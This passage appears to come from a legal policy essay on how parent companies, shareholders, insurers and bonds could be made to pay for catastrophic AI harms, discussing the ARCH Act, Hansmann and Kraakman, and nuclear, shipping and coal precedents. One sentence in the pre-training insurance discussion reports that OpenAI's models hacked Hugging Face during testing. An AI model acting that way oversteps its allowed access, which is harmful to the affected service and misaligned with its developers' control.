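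Akzo Nobel argued that a broad view of these ties would amount to strict liability. The court answered that the economic unit had broken the rules and that the parent was part of that unit. This answer is somewhat circular, since the presumption puts the parent in the unit. The Commission argued more convincingly that the parent has the information about how its group works and should therefore have to produce it.

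Parents seldom rebut the presumption. Air Liquide got a decision about its subsidiary Chemoxal annulled, but the law firm Soulier Avocats notes that it won on procedure. The Commission had called Air Liquide's evidence insufficient without explaining why, and the EU's General Court did not decide whether the evidence was good enough.

*Akzo Nobel* was about a fine, but the Court of Justice has since applied the same idea of an undertaking to suits for compensation. In *Sumal* (2021), it held that a customer overcharged by a truck cartel could sue a subsidiary for its parent's infringement if the subsidiary's business was connected to that infringement.

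If an American liability law included a similar presumption, P would have to prove that S chose its own model, budget and release date. Few parents could prove that for a project this expensive. But a parent that did would owe nothing, and S would have as little reason to be careful as before. The pension rule does not accept independence as a defence, so it is the better model if the aim is to give someone with money a reason to prevent the catastrophe.

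### From the enterprise to its shareholders

"The Theory of Enterprise Entity" (1947), by the law professor Adolf Berle, offers a general theory for treating a group of companies as one debtor. Berle argued that legal personality exists so that a real business can operate, and that if the paperwork divides one business among several companies, courts should look to the business as a whole. Judge Fuld cited the article in *Walkovszky*.

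Enterprise liability would easily combine the assets of S and T, but they total only $1 billion. It would reach P's $200 billion only if P is part of the same business. P clearly is if it sells the model under its own name. If P is a holding company that also owns supermarkets and a railway, a court would have to decide whether the AI business includes P.

Hansmann and Kraakman (1991), in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, avoided this question by proposing to end limited liability for torts altogether. It would still bind lenders, who can negotiate their own protection. If a company could not pay its tort victims, each shareholder would owe part of the shortfall in proportion to its shares:

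$$\text{shareholder's debt} = \text{fraction of shares} \times (\text{damages} - \text{company's assets})$$

Suppose P owns 90% of S and an investment fund owns 10%. After S has paid its $0.5 billion, $19.5 billion remains. The fund owes $1.95 billion and P owes $17.55 billion. If the fund has only $0.4 billion, the victims lose the other $1.55 billion, because P does not owe the fund's share. Under joint and several liability, victims could collect the whole $19.5 billion from P, but they could also collect it all from a rich fund with a 10% stake.

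The pro rata rule also has no ownership threshold. If P sold 21% of S, it would fall outside the 80% pension test and owe nothing under that test, but under the pro rata rule it would still owe 79% of the shortfall, or $15.4 billion. Hansmann and Kraakman considered the ease of avoiding thresholds a decisive reason not to limit liability to parent companies. If a rule covered only wholly owned subsidiaries, parents would sell 5% of the shares to the public, and if it covered only majority stakes, they would keep 49% and still run the company.

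### Objections to shareholder liability

Shares in public companies change hands constantly, so the law must specify which shareholders are liable. If liability fell on whoever held shares at the time of judgment, investors would sell beforehand to people who could not pay. Using the date of injury instead might require a court handling asbestos claims to examine twenty years of share records. Hansmann and Kraakman assign liability to whoever holds shares on the earliest of three dates: when victims file claims, when managers learn that claims are very likely, or when the company dissolves without a successor. Anyone who buys shares after that date is not liable for those claims.

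The pro rata rule also avoids a problem critics raised, that shareholders would waste money investigating one another. Each holder's risk depends only on their own stake, whereas under joint and several liability it also depends on whether the others can pay. Shareholders would study the company's accident risks more closely, which is partly the rule's purpose.

The fear that investors would abandon the stock market is harder to dismiss. Hansmann and Kraakman replied that people accept unlimited liability whenever they drive a car. They also pointed to California, which made shareholders liable pro rata from 1849 to 1931 without obviously doing serious damage to its industry, though tort claims against shareholders were apparently rare then.

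Hansmann and Kraakman assumed that even a catastrophe would rarely exceed a public company's value by more than five times. A small investor with $5,000 of a $100,000 portfolio in such a company would then lose at most another $25,000. S's shortfall is 39 times its assets. If its shares were worth only as much as those assets, an investor with a $5,000 stake would owe $195,000, almost twice the whole portfolio. No sensible small investor would buy shares in S until S had far more capital or insurance. Hansmann and Kraakman would probably count that as a success. P's own shareholders face much less risk, because P can pay $20 billion itself.

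Collecting from thousands of shareholders would be tedious but possible. Bankruptcy trustees already collect from large groups of people, and a court could charge the costs of collection to anyone who refused to pay. Institutions also held about 45% of American shares when Hansmann and Kraakman wrote, so much of the liability would fall on them rather than on individuals.

Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor, objected that the shares of dangerous companies would move to investors whom American courts could not reach. Hansmann and Kraakman replied in *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability* (1992). They suggested requiring that at least 60% of the shareholders in risky industries be within the courts' reach, with an exemption for companies that bought a lot of insurance. They admitted that the 60% figure was arbitrary and that foreign shareholders were their hardest problem.

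Some people with asbestos diseases went uncompensated, though Schley calls limited liability a "phantom problem" and asks where all the uncompensated victims are. By 1991, according to Hansmann and Kraakman, asbestos claims had bankrupted eleven major companies. The trust for victims of the largest, Johns-Manville, had used up its $1.7 billion after settling 25,000 of more than 140,000 claims. Other shortfalls stay hidden because victims of a company worth $3 billion may settle for $2.5 billion even if it did $10 billion of harm.

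*Against Limited Liability* (LoPucki 2026) proposes a simpler federal rule that would make only an entity's controllers liable for its torts. Victims could usually bring one lawsuit instead of thousands. Whoever controlled the entity at the time of the wrongful act would be liable, so P could not escape by selling S after a reckless release but before the resulting disaster. But the test is actual control, not the ability to control, so a parent that leaves S to run itself might escape liability under this rule too.

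Most of the provisions for dispersed shareholders are unnecessary for P and S. Hansmann and Kraakman expected their rule to be used mainly against parents and owners of closely held companies, and wanted it to cover public shareholders chiefly so that parents could not escape liability by selling shares. Parents seem less likely to escape this way in frontier AI than in oil shipping, because an oil company can sell a tanker and hire it back, whereas P would have to give up control of a project on which its future may depend. Making majority owners fully liable and other corporate investors liable pro rata would achieve most of the benefit, though independent laboratories would pay more to raise money.

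### The ARCH Act's chain of development

The ARCH Act extends liability along the supply chain as well as within a corporate group. The Future of Life Institute's text makes all frontier AI developers in a model's "chain of development" jointly and severally liable. The chain consists of developers whose acts or omissions in designing, training, modifying or releasing the model, or an earlier one, contributed to what caused the harm. It excludes anyone whose contribution was so remote that no reasonable jury could call it a proximate cause.

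The chain expressly includes the developer of a base model from which someone distilled the harmful model. The act applies the 10^26 figure only to developers and defines a frontier model by what it can do, so T's distilled student can count as one even though it took far too little compute to cross any threshold. S used 1.2×10^26 operations to train the teacher, so it is liable for a catastrophe the student causes if the student was capable of causing one.

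But every company in the chain has to be a frontier AI developer, through either its own training run or shared day-to-day management. The results for P's group vary a good deal:

| Facts | Who is strictly liable | Most that victims can collect under the act |
|---|---|---|
| P manages S and T, and the court finds one training run | P, S and T | $20 billion |
| P manages S and T, and the court finds two smaller runs | Nobody | Nothing |
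| S trains the whole model and P leaves it alone | S | $0.5 billion |
| S trains a teacher, T distils it, and P manages both | P, S and T | $20 billion |
| S trains a teacher, T distils it, and P leaves both alone | S | $0.5 billion |

The act exempts deployers, resellers, cloud companies, universities and other outsiders, unless they are a parent, subsidiary or affiliate of a developer in the chain "under common control through day-to-day managerial authority". It isn't clear whether the quoted phrase applies to parents or only to affiliates. If it applies only to affiliates, a parent P that doesn't manage the developer day to day loses the exemption. But losing it wouldn't make P liable, because P still isn't a frontier developer.

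A similar problem arises if S trains the model and T only sells access to it. Common management makes T a frontier developer and removes its exemption, but T may not be in the chain, because it did not design, train or modify anything. The victims would have to argue that selling access counts as releasing the model. This could matter a lot if T collected all the group's revenue from customers. The law would fix both problems if it also made any company that fails the independence conditions liable as if it were a developer in the chain.

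### Who pays for a poor downstream developer

Suppose an unrelated company, U, has $100 billion and publishes the weights of a model that took 2×10^26 operations to train. A start-up with $0.5 billion fine-tunes the model with another 10^22 operations, accidentally removes some of its safeguards, and sells the result. The new version causes $20 billion of harm.

The act exempts the start-up because it is not a frontier developer. U owes the full $20 billion if the harm was reasonably foreseeable and happened within five years of the release. Victims could still sue the start-up for negligence, because the act preserves other claims. The act voids any licence term that would make the start-up reimburse U.

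The drafters evidently intend this result. In its summary, the Future of Life Institute (2026) objects to frontier companies pushing liability onto smaller firms, and the bill's findings state that no downstream provider could absorb harm on this scale. This argument is fair when the danger was already in U's model, but weaker when the start-up created it. If a thousand companies fine-tune U's model and each adds a yearly catastrophe risk of 0.001%, U's expected liability rises by about $200 million a year, and U cannot supervise any of them.

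The five-year limit may also protect U less than it appears to. The limit is in a separate clause on open weights. The general rule has no such limit and makes developers in the chain, including those that released weights, liable for "all catastrophic harm". A court would probably let the specific clause prevail, but the act does not say so. The clause also refers to a "high-capability AI model", which the act never defines.

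Suppose the start-up has spent most of its money on another 1.2×10^26 operations of training. It is then a frontier developer too, and each company is liable for the full $20 billion. A developer that pays can seek contribution from the others according to how much each one's work caused the harm, how much it shaped the model's deployment, and how close its actions were to the harm. If a court assigned 30% to U and 70% to the start-up, their shares would be $6 billion and $14 billion. But the start-up has at most $0.5 billion, so U would pay at least $19.5 billion.

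Joint and several liability always works this way, so the drafters must have expected solvent developers to pay for insolvent ones. This fits awkwardly with the bill's stated purpose of placing costs on those whose activity creates the risk, because U pays $13.5 billion for risk that the start-up created. If the law limited U to its own share, the victims would lose that $13.5 billion.

U has more ways to protect itself in this second case. The ban on reimbursement clauses covers only promises by companies that are not frontier developers, so U could require the start-up to reimburse it and to prove beforehand that it had the money. U can do this only if it licenses the model to known customers, because anyone can download published weights. The act therefore gives wealthy developers a strong reason to stop publishing weights. Whether that is good or bad depends on how dangerous open models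 are.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a companion model bill, would reach the same companies in a different way. It would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, and authorize joint and several liability across the AI value chain.

### Suing a parent in another state

A statute can make P liable without giving a particular court power over P. The Constitution limits this power, called personal jurisdiction, and the Supreme Court tightened the limits in *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014). Argentine plaintiffs had sued the German carmaker in California over a subsidiary's alleged part in killings and torture in Argentina, relying on another subsidiary's large business in California to establish jurisdiction. The Court held that a company can be sued on any subject only where it is "at home", which normally means where it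 is incorporated or has its headquarters.

Elsewhere, the lawsuit has to relate to the company's own dealings with the state. Suppose P is a Delaware company with its headquarters in Washington State, and S's model injures people in Illinois. The victims can sue P in Delaware or Washington. They can probably also sue it in Illinois if P itself decided to offer the model to customers there. If P is liable only because it owns S, their case for suing it in Illinois is much weaker, since courts do not automatically treat a subsidiary's business as its parent's. The school district in *Sonora Diamond* lost on this issue.

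Direct liability therefore has a procedural advantage over liability by ownership, because the conduct that makes P liable also helps connect it to the state. The ARCH Act applies whenever a resident suffers catastrophic harm or someone uses the model from within the state, but that coverage cannot give an Illinois court jurisdiction that the Constitution does not allow.

If the victims sue in Washington, the judge must still decide whether to apply Illinois's rule on parents. Hansmann and Kraakman argued that shareholder liability for torts is a matter of tort law, so the law of the place of injury should govern it. Otherwise, they argued, states could attract companies by protecting shareholders at the expense of victims elsewhere. They also expected courts where the injury occurred to have jurisdiction over the shareholders, but they were writing 23 years before *Daimler*. Even then, they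 reported, the law professor Janet Cooper Alexander thought that jurisdictional rules would prevent a state from adopting their scheme alone, but that Congress could adopt it.

Requiring P to consent to being sued solves much of the problem. In *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023), the Supreme Court narrowly upheld a Pennsylvania law under which companies that register to do business in the state agree to be sued there on any claim. A legislature could bar S from offering a frontier model in the state until P files a similar agreement covering catastrophic harm. P might challenge this as a burden on interstate commerce, a question *Mallory* left open. Congress has more freedom, because the Court held in *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025) that the Constitution's limits on state courts' jurisdiction do not apply in the same way to federal legislation.

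### Collecting from a foreign parent

If P is foreign and keeps its assets abroad, the victims also need a foreign court to enforce the judgment. The English Court of Appeal refused to do this in *Adams v Cape Industries* (1990). Cape, an English company, mined asbestos in South Africa and sold it in the United States through a subsidiary. Workers from a factory in Texas won more than $15 million in an American court. Cape had no assets there and did not defend the case. The Court of Appeal's reason was that Cape had neither been present in the United States nor agreed to the American court's jurisdiction. It also refused to treat Cape and its subsidiaries as one company, and it accepted that a group may use a subsidiary to keep future liabilities away from the parent.

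An American law that made P liable as an owner would not have changed that result, because the English court objected to the American court's jurisdiction. A signed consent to be sued in America would have changed it, since English courts generally enforce a foreign money judgment against a company that agreed to be sued in that court.

LoPucki would require the owners who control businesses operating in the United States to give this consent wherever they live, and would bar anyone who left a judgment unpaid from doing business there. The ban would be a serious threat to a foreign parent whose subsidiary sells to American customers, but no threat to a foreign laboratory that publishes its weights for free and sells nothing in the country.

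## Requiring capital, insurance or guarantees in advance

Making parent companies liable does not help victims when the developer has no rich parent, or when its parent is abroad and victims cannot collect from it. A financial responsibility rule bars a company from a dangerous activity until it shows that it could pay for the resulting harm.

Governments require drivers, building contractors and nuclear operators to have capital, insurance or guarantees in advance. How well these rules protect victims depends on the amount required. New York's $10,000 insurance minimum for taxis was too low to cover John Walkovszky's claim after a taxi hit him.

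The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act does not require developers to hold capital, buy insurance or post a bond. The FRONTIER Act relies on private auditors, whom a new Under Secretary of Commerce would license and oversee (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Weil (2026) argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that Congress could connect this system to compulsory insurance with a single amendment.

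However, insurance cannot replace liability. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* to advisers who had suggested that insurance alone would make AI companies bear their costs. A liability insurer pays only what its customer owes, so a developer that owes nothing has no liability to insure.

### Who must show what, and before which step

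The rule has to apply before training as well as before release, because a model can cause harm while its developer is still testing it. OpenAI's models did so when they hacked Hugging Face. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of an earlier article, proposes insurance for both stages. The amount would depend on the dangerous capabilities the developer expects before training and those it measures before deployment.

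The developer would send its proof to a regulator, which would issue a certificate. An insurance policy should cover the model rather than one named subsidiary, so that victims can collect whether a court holds S or T liable.

Other industries set the required amount in ways that are hard to copy for AI. Ship operators must show they can pay their maximum legal liability, nuclear operators must buy as much insurance as the market offers, and coal companies must cover the estimated cost of restoring the land. The ARCH Act has no upper limit on damages, insurers sell little cover for AI catastrophes, and nobody can estimate the cost of such catastrophes with much confidence. A legislature would have to choose a figure or let a regulator choose one.

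The rule also needs a penalty for letting cover lapse. If S runs the model on its own servers, the regulator can order S to switch it off, but that won't work once S has published the weights. The ARCH Act holds a developer responsible for published weights for five years, and victims have six years to sue after they discover an injury. S should therefore have to buy cover for the whole period before publishing, because it would have little reason to renew a yearly policy afterwards.

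### How each instrument can fail

The law could require S to hold $5 billion of its own. A net-worth test would be too weak, because S could count its model weights, which might be impossible to sell after a catastrophe. The money should be in cash or government bonds, in an account that S cannot draw on or pledge to lenders. Setting aside $5 billion is an expensive way to prepare for an event with a 1% chance of happening each year.

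Insurance is cheaper because the insurer can use the same capital to back many customers, but policies can exclude some harms. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude failures of critical infrastructure, one of the ARCH Act's categories of catastrophic harm. An insurer might also refuse to pay because S described its safety tests inaccurately or missed a premium. A statute can require the insurer to pay victims anyway and let it recover the money from S.

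With a surety bond, a financial company (the surety) promises to pay if S doesn't, and S must then reimburse it. The surety mostly examines S's credit, not its safety work. Since S could never repay $5 billion, the surety would probably want P to promise reimbursement, and the bond would then amount to a parent guarantee plus the surety's fee.

P could instead guarantee S's debts. This costs P nothing unless S causes harm, and victims don't have to pierce the corporate veil. But victims can collect on the guarantee only what P is able to pay when they claim. A state that added this option to the ARCH Act would also have to exempt guarantees and insurance policies from the act's ban on reimbursement clauses.

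Some large companies insure themselves, often through a captive, an insurer owned by the company it covers. A captive with $5 billion in reserves protects victims as well as an ordinary insurer does. If it has only $1 billion and an informal understanding that P will supply the rest, victims are less well protected, because limited liability shields P from the captive's debts just as it does from S's.

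### A $5 billion requirement for S

Suppose again that S does all the training and that the $50 million precaution would halve its 1% yearly chance of a $20 billion catastrophe. The table assumes that a capital rule raises S's own assets to $5 billion, and that the other instruments pay in addition to the $0.5 billion S already has. The last column shows how much the precaution would save P's group each year in expected losses and premiums.

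| How S meets the requirement | Victims collect | Yearly saving from the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Capital in a protected account | $5 billion | $25 million |
| Guarantee from P, or a bond that P must reimburse | $5.5 billion | $27.5 million |
| Insurance priced at expected claims | $5.5 billion | $27.5 million |
| Insurance at the same price with or without the precaution | $5.5 billion | $2.5 million |
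| Captive that holds only $1 billion | $1.5 billion | $7.5 million |

With the rule, victims recover at most 27.5% of their losses, compared with 2.5% without it, and at least $14.5 billion stays uncovered. None of these arrangements makes the precaution worth $50 million to the group. An insurer whose premiums equal expected claims would also have little reason to require the precaution, which would save it only $25 million a year.

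P still gains by using S. If S holds $5 billion and skips the precaution, the group expects to lose $50 million a year plus the cost of tying up the capital, compared with $150 million if P trained the model itself.

Insurance priced well above expected claims could give S a stronger incentive to take the precaution. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) assumes that investors covering AI catastrophes would charge five to seven times the expected loss. S would then pay $250 million to $350 million a year for $5 billion of cover. Spending $50 million on the precaution would halve that premium, saving at least $125 million, provided the investors could verify that S had taken it. S would also have to consider whether the model was worth training at that price.

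An unlimited guarantee from P would work better than any of the $5 billion options. Victims would collect the full $20 billion, the precaution would save the group $100 million a year, and P would not have to set aside any cash. A legislature could require this guarantee from rich parent companies and require the fixed sum only from independent developers.

### Nuclear operators and the shared pool

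American nuclear operators have been subject to a financial responsibility rule since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of coverage. Each site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 covered reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, regardless of who caused the accident. With a possible 5% surcharge, the two layers provide about $16.3 billion.

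Operators must give up most legal defences after a severe release, and in return the act caps their liability at the total of the two layers. Congress would have to decide who pays for any harm above that cap. A pool of this size would cover about four-fifths of the harm in the example, but collecting the owners' full contributions would take more than six years, because no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in one year.

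The second layer has never had to pay. Three Mile Island, the accident with the most claims, led to about $71 million in payments, whereas the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The American system has handled small claims, but nobody knows how smoothly it would raise $15 billion.

Compulsory insurance may have made nuclear plants safer. According to Trout, American Nuclear Insurers, which sells the cover, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on the results. The operators also created their own inspection body after Three Mile Island. In one case, according to Trout's 2024 paper, this body shared unheeded warnings with a utility's board and the government regulator, which led to the chief executive's dismissal. Government safety rules also apply, so it is hard to tell how much the insurance contributed.

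The act also has a threshold problem much like the one with split training runs. Only reactors of at least 100 megawatts have to contribute to the shared layer. NuScale, a reactor company, has designed a plant with up to six 77-megawatt reactors in one pool of water. The plant could generate 462 megawatts without contributing, and it would need at most $74 million of private insurance. NuScale may have chosen that size for engineering reasons, but if the law counted the whole plant's capacity, the size of each reactor wouldn't determine whether the plant had to contribute.

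Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a similar pool for AI, which would make frontier companies jointly liable for damages that one of them could not pay. If five other developers had to split the $14.5 billion that S and its insurer could not cover, each would owe $2.9 billion. S's precaution would save the five a total of $72.5 million a year, so they would have good reason to insist on it or even pay for it themselves.

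They could do that only if S let its competitors examine its safety work. Five companies are also a much weaker pool than the owners of 95 reactors. An AI catastrophe could frighten investors away from the whole industry and leave all five short of money when the payments came due.

### Certificates for ships

Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, ships over 300 gross tons generally need a Certificate of Financial Responsibility to use American waters. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Financial Responsibility—Vessels; Superseded Pollution Funds* extended this requirement to all tank vessels over 100 gross tons, starting in January 2022. Operators must apply at least 21 days ahead, and since March 2026 the Coast Guard has refused to speed up urgent applications, according to NNPC Marine's *Changes to the Processing of Urgent Applications* (2026). The Coast Guard can turn away or detain a ship without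 a certificate.

The U.S. Coast Guard explained in a 2020 proposal that a ship's operator must show funds equal to the ship's maximum liability for oil spills. Under limits that took effect in 2023, that is about $250 million for a double-hulled tanker of 100,000 gross tons. The calculation is simple because the law caps liability according to the ship's size. The cap does not apply if the operator was grossly negligent, but the guarantor still owes only the certified amount.

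Victims can sue the guarantor directly, and it cannot refuse to pay because the shipowner missed a premium. The mutual insurers that cover most of the world's large ships refused to be guarantors on those terms. Before the rule took full effect for tankers at the end of 1994, the industry warned that oil deliveries might stop. New specialist guarantors opened in time, and deliveries continued.

This suggests that a firm deadline can create a market. But the new guarantors expected to pay only in unusual cases because the old mutuals still insured the ships, an advantage an AI insurer would lack.

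If a spill costs more than the limit, a federal fund can pay the rest. The fund's main income has been a fixed tax on each barrel of oil. Trout argues that such funds do nothing to encourage care, because careful and careless companies pay the same rate.

### Coal companies that guaranteed themselves

A 1977 federal law requires coal companies to post a bond before mining, so that the state can restore the land if the company doesn't. States could accept a self-bond, which is just the company's own promise, from companies that passed tests of financial strength. In 2015 and 2016, three of the largest coal companies, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, went bankrupt with about $2 billion in self-bonds between them.

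Peabody had qualified for self-bonding using the accounts of a subsidiary that looked healthier than the heavily indebted parent. Wyoming acted too late with Alpha, telling the company in May 2015 that it no longer qualified and had 90 days to replace $411 million of self-bonds. Alpha filed for bankruptcy in August, and the state accepted a priority claim of $61 million while the case continued. Once a company is struggling, a regulator has no good option, because demanding better security may push the company into bankruptcy.

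Taxpayers avoided most of the cost because most of the mines kept operating, and the reorganized companies or new owners replaced most of the self-bonds with surety bonds. An AI developer whose model had just caused a catastrophe might have more trouble finding a buyer. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, suggested that Congress consider abolishing self-bonding.

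A regulator that accepts P's guarantee for S should therefore examine the accounts of the company at the top of the group. It should also demand other security while P can still afford it, for example when P's net assets fall below five times the guaranteed amount.

### Insurers as safety inspectors

Compulsory insurance would also give an outside company a financial reason to examine a developer's safety work, because an insurer that approved a reckless developer would have to pay some of the damages. Weil contrasts insurers with the auditors in the FRONTIER Act, whom developers would choose and pay. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis.

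Weil would have the government set minimum cover and check insurers' finances, but leave the technical judgments to the insurers. They would base premiums on a model's training compute, its safety evaluations and how widely the developer planned to deploy it. Policies would last a year, and a new frontier training run or a decision to publish weights would trigger another review.

Trout proposes a narrower mandate for a few frontier developers, covering specific catastrophes that insurers usually exclude. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover. Trout expects that if the law instead required about $100 million of cover for a wide range of harms, insurers would compete for customers and wait to learn about the risk from claims.

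Trout prefers a mutual insurer, owned by the companies it insures. The developers would share the savings from preventing accidents and could lend the mutual their engineers. If they refused to form a mutual, the state could force insurance companies to offer cover jointly.

Trout would also ban captives that insure only their owner. The ban seems unnecessary for ensuring that P can pay, but Trout worries more about overconfidence and the race between developers, which affect rich companies too. A captive is unlikely to challenge its owner's judgment. One compromise would be to accept P's guarantee for most of the liability but require outside insurance for the first $2 billion, so that an independent insurer still had reason to inspect the group.

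Daniel Schwarcz (not the Schwarcz who answered LoPucki) and Wolff, in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), doubt that insurers would make good inspectors. Their evidence comes from more than two decades of insurance against cyberattacks. Most companies kept attacks secret, so insurers had little data, and a surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 took them by surprise. Many customers' premiums doubled or tripled.

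Cyber insurers mostly relied on questionnaires, partly because more intrusive checks might have driven customers away. They based most premiums on revenue or industry, so companies got little discount for improving their security. Lawyers supplied by insurers sometimes discouraged written records of which safeguards had failed, because the records might help someone sue. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers reduced their customers' legal exposure more than the danger itself.

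The same practices would work badly for S, which has no revenue yet and would pay a small premium however dangerous its model was. Trout replies that insurers can refuse to cover a company until it adopts particular safeguards. Even a crude premium would discourage some risky projects. A single compulsory insurer would also face less pressure to be lenient, since its customers could not move to a competitor, although a mutual might still be lenient because its customers own it.

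Some evidence from other industries supports Trout. Yin, Kunreuther and White, whom Trout cites, found that leaks from underground fuel tanks fell by more than 20% after Michigan replaced a public cleanup fund with private insurance priced by risk. But those insurers had records of thousands of leaks to learn from.

Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have governments require companies to report incidents, as SB 53 does for some companies. Governments could require both reporting and insurance, and the reports would give insurers some of the data they need.

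### Punitive damages for near misses

No private insurer could pay for a catastrophe that cost trillions of dollars. For those risks, Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. A developer would pay them after a smaller accident that revealed a risk of something much worse. In simplified form, the award would be:

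$$\text{award} = \frac{\text{yearly chance of catastrophe} \times \text{harm nobody could pay for}}{\text{yearly chance of a related near miss}}$$

Suppose S's model has a 0.01% yearly chance of causing $1 trillion of harm and a 2% yearly chance of a near miss, a related accident that causes only $10 million of harm. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $100 million a year. If S had to pay $5 billion after each near miss, it would also expect to pay $100 million a year.

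A developer might respond by preventing the small accidents without making the catastrophe less likely. In the discussion under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil answers that the award should depend heavily on how much precautions against the smaller harm also reduce the larger risk, and accepts that the method works poorly for catastrophes that would come without near misses.

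Courts would probably need new legislation to make such awards. They currently award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on a catastrophe that did not happen. The Constitution is also an obstacle, because the Supreme Court indicated in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. Punitive damages of $5 billion would be 500 times compensation of $10 million. An earlier ruling, *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), gives Weil's proposal some support because it let courts consider the harm that a defendant's conduct could have caused.

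S could not pay $5 billion. California and New York don't let insurers cover punitive damages, so a compulsory policy might not pay them either. The proposal would therefore need a rule that made P liable for the punitive damages, or an exception that let insurers cover them.

### Capacity, prices and small developers

A $5 billion requirement is about ten times what the market seems ready to supply. After talking to insurers, Trout expected a few of them to offer perhaps a few hundred million dollars of cover, at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the policy limit. A typical cyber policy costs 0.05% to 0.5%. Trout thought a developer would probably find no seller for cover much above $500 million.

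Insurers have recently been asking state regulators to let them exclude AI damage from corporate policies, and regulators approved more than 80% of these requests, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

Other investors could provide some of the money. Reti and Weil propose catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate company and receive a high return, but lose some or all of it if a specified disaster happens. The money is set aside in advance, so victims don't depend on an insurer staying solvent.

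Reti and Weil estimate that five laboratories paying $10 million a year each could support $350 million to $500 million of cover, which might grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Reti runs a start-up that measures AI risk, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. The bonds would need a workable definition of an AI disaster. Waiting for a court judgment would be slow, but an automatic trigger could miss a catastrophe.

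Insurers can set a price without data on past losses. Weil points out that they covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a record of accidents. Trout's case studies suggest that insurers do reasonably well when they know about a danger but are unsure how likely it is. They did badly with dangers they had hardly considered, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the long business closures during the pandemic. An AI policy could easily include both kinds of danger.

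Weil argues that a developer that cannot afford its premium should slow down or change direction. This is reasonable if the premium reflects the danger, but a high price may only mean that few insurers are willing to sell. If no insurer is willing, the rule becomes a ban on training. A legislature could avoid this by requiring about $500 million at first and raising the amount as the market grows.

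Even then, the rule would favour large groups. At annual rates of 6% to 10%, $500 million of cover would cost an independent start-up with S's balance sheet $30 million to $50 million a year, while P could guarantee S without paying anyone. Cover of $5 billion would cost the start-up $300 million to $500 million a year, which could use up all of its assets in the first year.

Trout suggests that smaller developers could carry less insurance, in proportion to their activity. That would help them compete, but a small company's model can still cause $20 billion of harm, and the victims would bear more of the loss.

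A government could instead insure losses above what private insurers will cover and charge each developer according to its risk, as Trout has also proposed. Small developers would then need less private capital, and victims would have someone able to pay them. But officials would have to estimate the risk themselves, and if they charged too little, taxpayers would subsidize the most dangerous projects.

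## Asset transfers, spin-offs and bankruptcy

The capital a developer shows before training helps victims only if the developer still has it after the catastrophe. Suppose S had $30 billion of its own capital when it trained the model, more than enough to pay for $20 billion of harm. A year after the release, S pays P a dividend of $29.5 billion, and two years after that the model causes the catastrophe. S is back to $0.5 billion, so the victims have to find a legal way to recover the dividend.

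### Recovering a dividend

Most American states have a version of the same uniform act on voidable transfers, which lawyers used to call fraudulent transfers. It lets creditors undo a transfer or collect its value from the recipient. There are three main grounds:

| Ground | What creditors must prove | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Actual intent | The debtor meant to hinder, delay or defraud a creditor | Creditors from before or after the transfer |
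| Too few assets | The debtor received less than fair value and kept unreasonably few assets for its business, or should have expected debts it could not pay | Creditors from before or after the transfer |
| Insolvency | The debtor received less than fair value and was insolvent, or became insolvent as a result | Only creditors whose claims arose before the transfer |

Creditors generally have four years from the transfer to sue. If they prove actual intent, they also have a year from when they could reasonably have discovered the transfer.

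S received nothing in return for the dividend, so the victims can easily show that it got less than fair value. Insolvency is harder to prove. In the 1988 Xonics case, Judge Richard Posner explained that a court should multiply a possible debt by the probability that the company will have to pay it. At a 1% yearly chance of $20 billion in damages, one year of risk counts as a debt of $0.2 billion, so S was still solvent with $0.5 billion. Five years of risk count as about $1 billion, which would make S insolvent. There is no settled rule for how many years a court should include.

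Even if S was insolvent, the victims had no claims when it paid the dividend, because nobody had been hurt yet. They could argue that they already had contingent claims, which the uniform act recognizes. Courts are reluctant to accept this when the victims had no earlier contact with the company. In the bankruptcy of the aircraft maker Piper, a representative filed a claim of about $100 million on behalf of people whom Piper's existing planes would later injure. A federal appeals court rejected it in 1995, because nobody could identify those people or connect them to Piper before the bankruptcy.

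Later creditors can use the second ground, which probably suits the victims better. The victims would argue that $0.5 billion was unreasonably little for a company running a dangerous model. P would answer that courts usually ask whether a company had enough cash for its foreseeable needs, and that S could have gone on paying its bills for decades if no catastrophe had occurred.

To prove actual intent, creditors usually rely on circumstances such as a transfer to a parent company, a transfer of nearly everything the debtor owned, or a lawsuit that was already threatened. S's dividend fits the first two, but profitable subsidiaries routinely pay dividends to their parents.

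The victims may do better if S goes bankrupt. A bankruptcy trustee can use the insolvency ground to challenge any transfer made in the two years before the filing, without finding a creditor from the time of the transfer. For older transfers, the trustee can use state law if one creditor from that time is still unpaid. Under *Moore v. Bay* (1931), the trustee can then recover the whole transfer for all the creditors, so a cloud company's old unpaid invoice for $50,000 could in principle allow the trustee to recover billions for creditors, including the victims.

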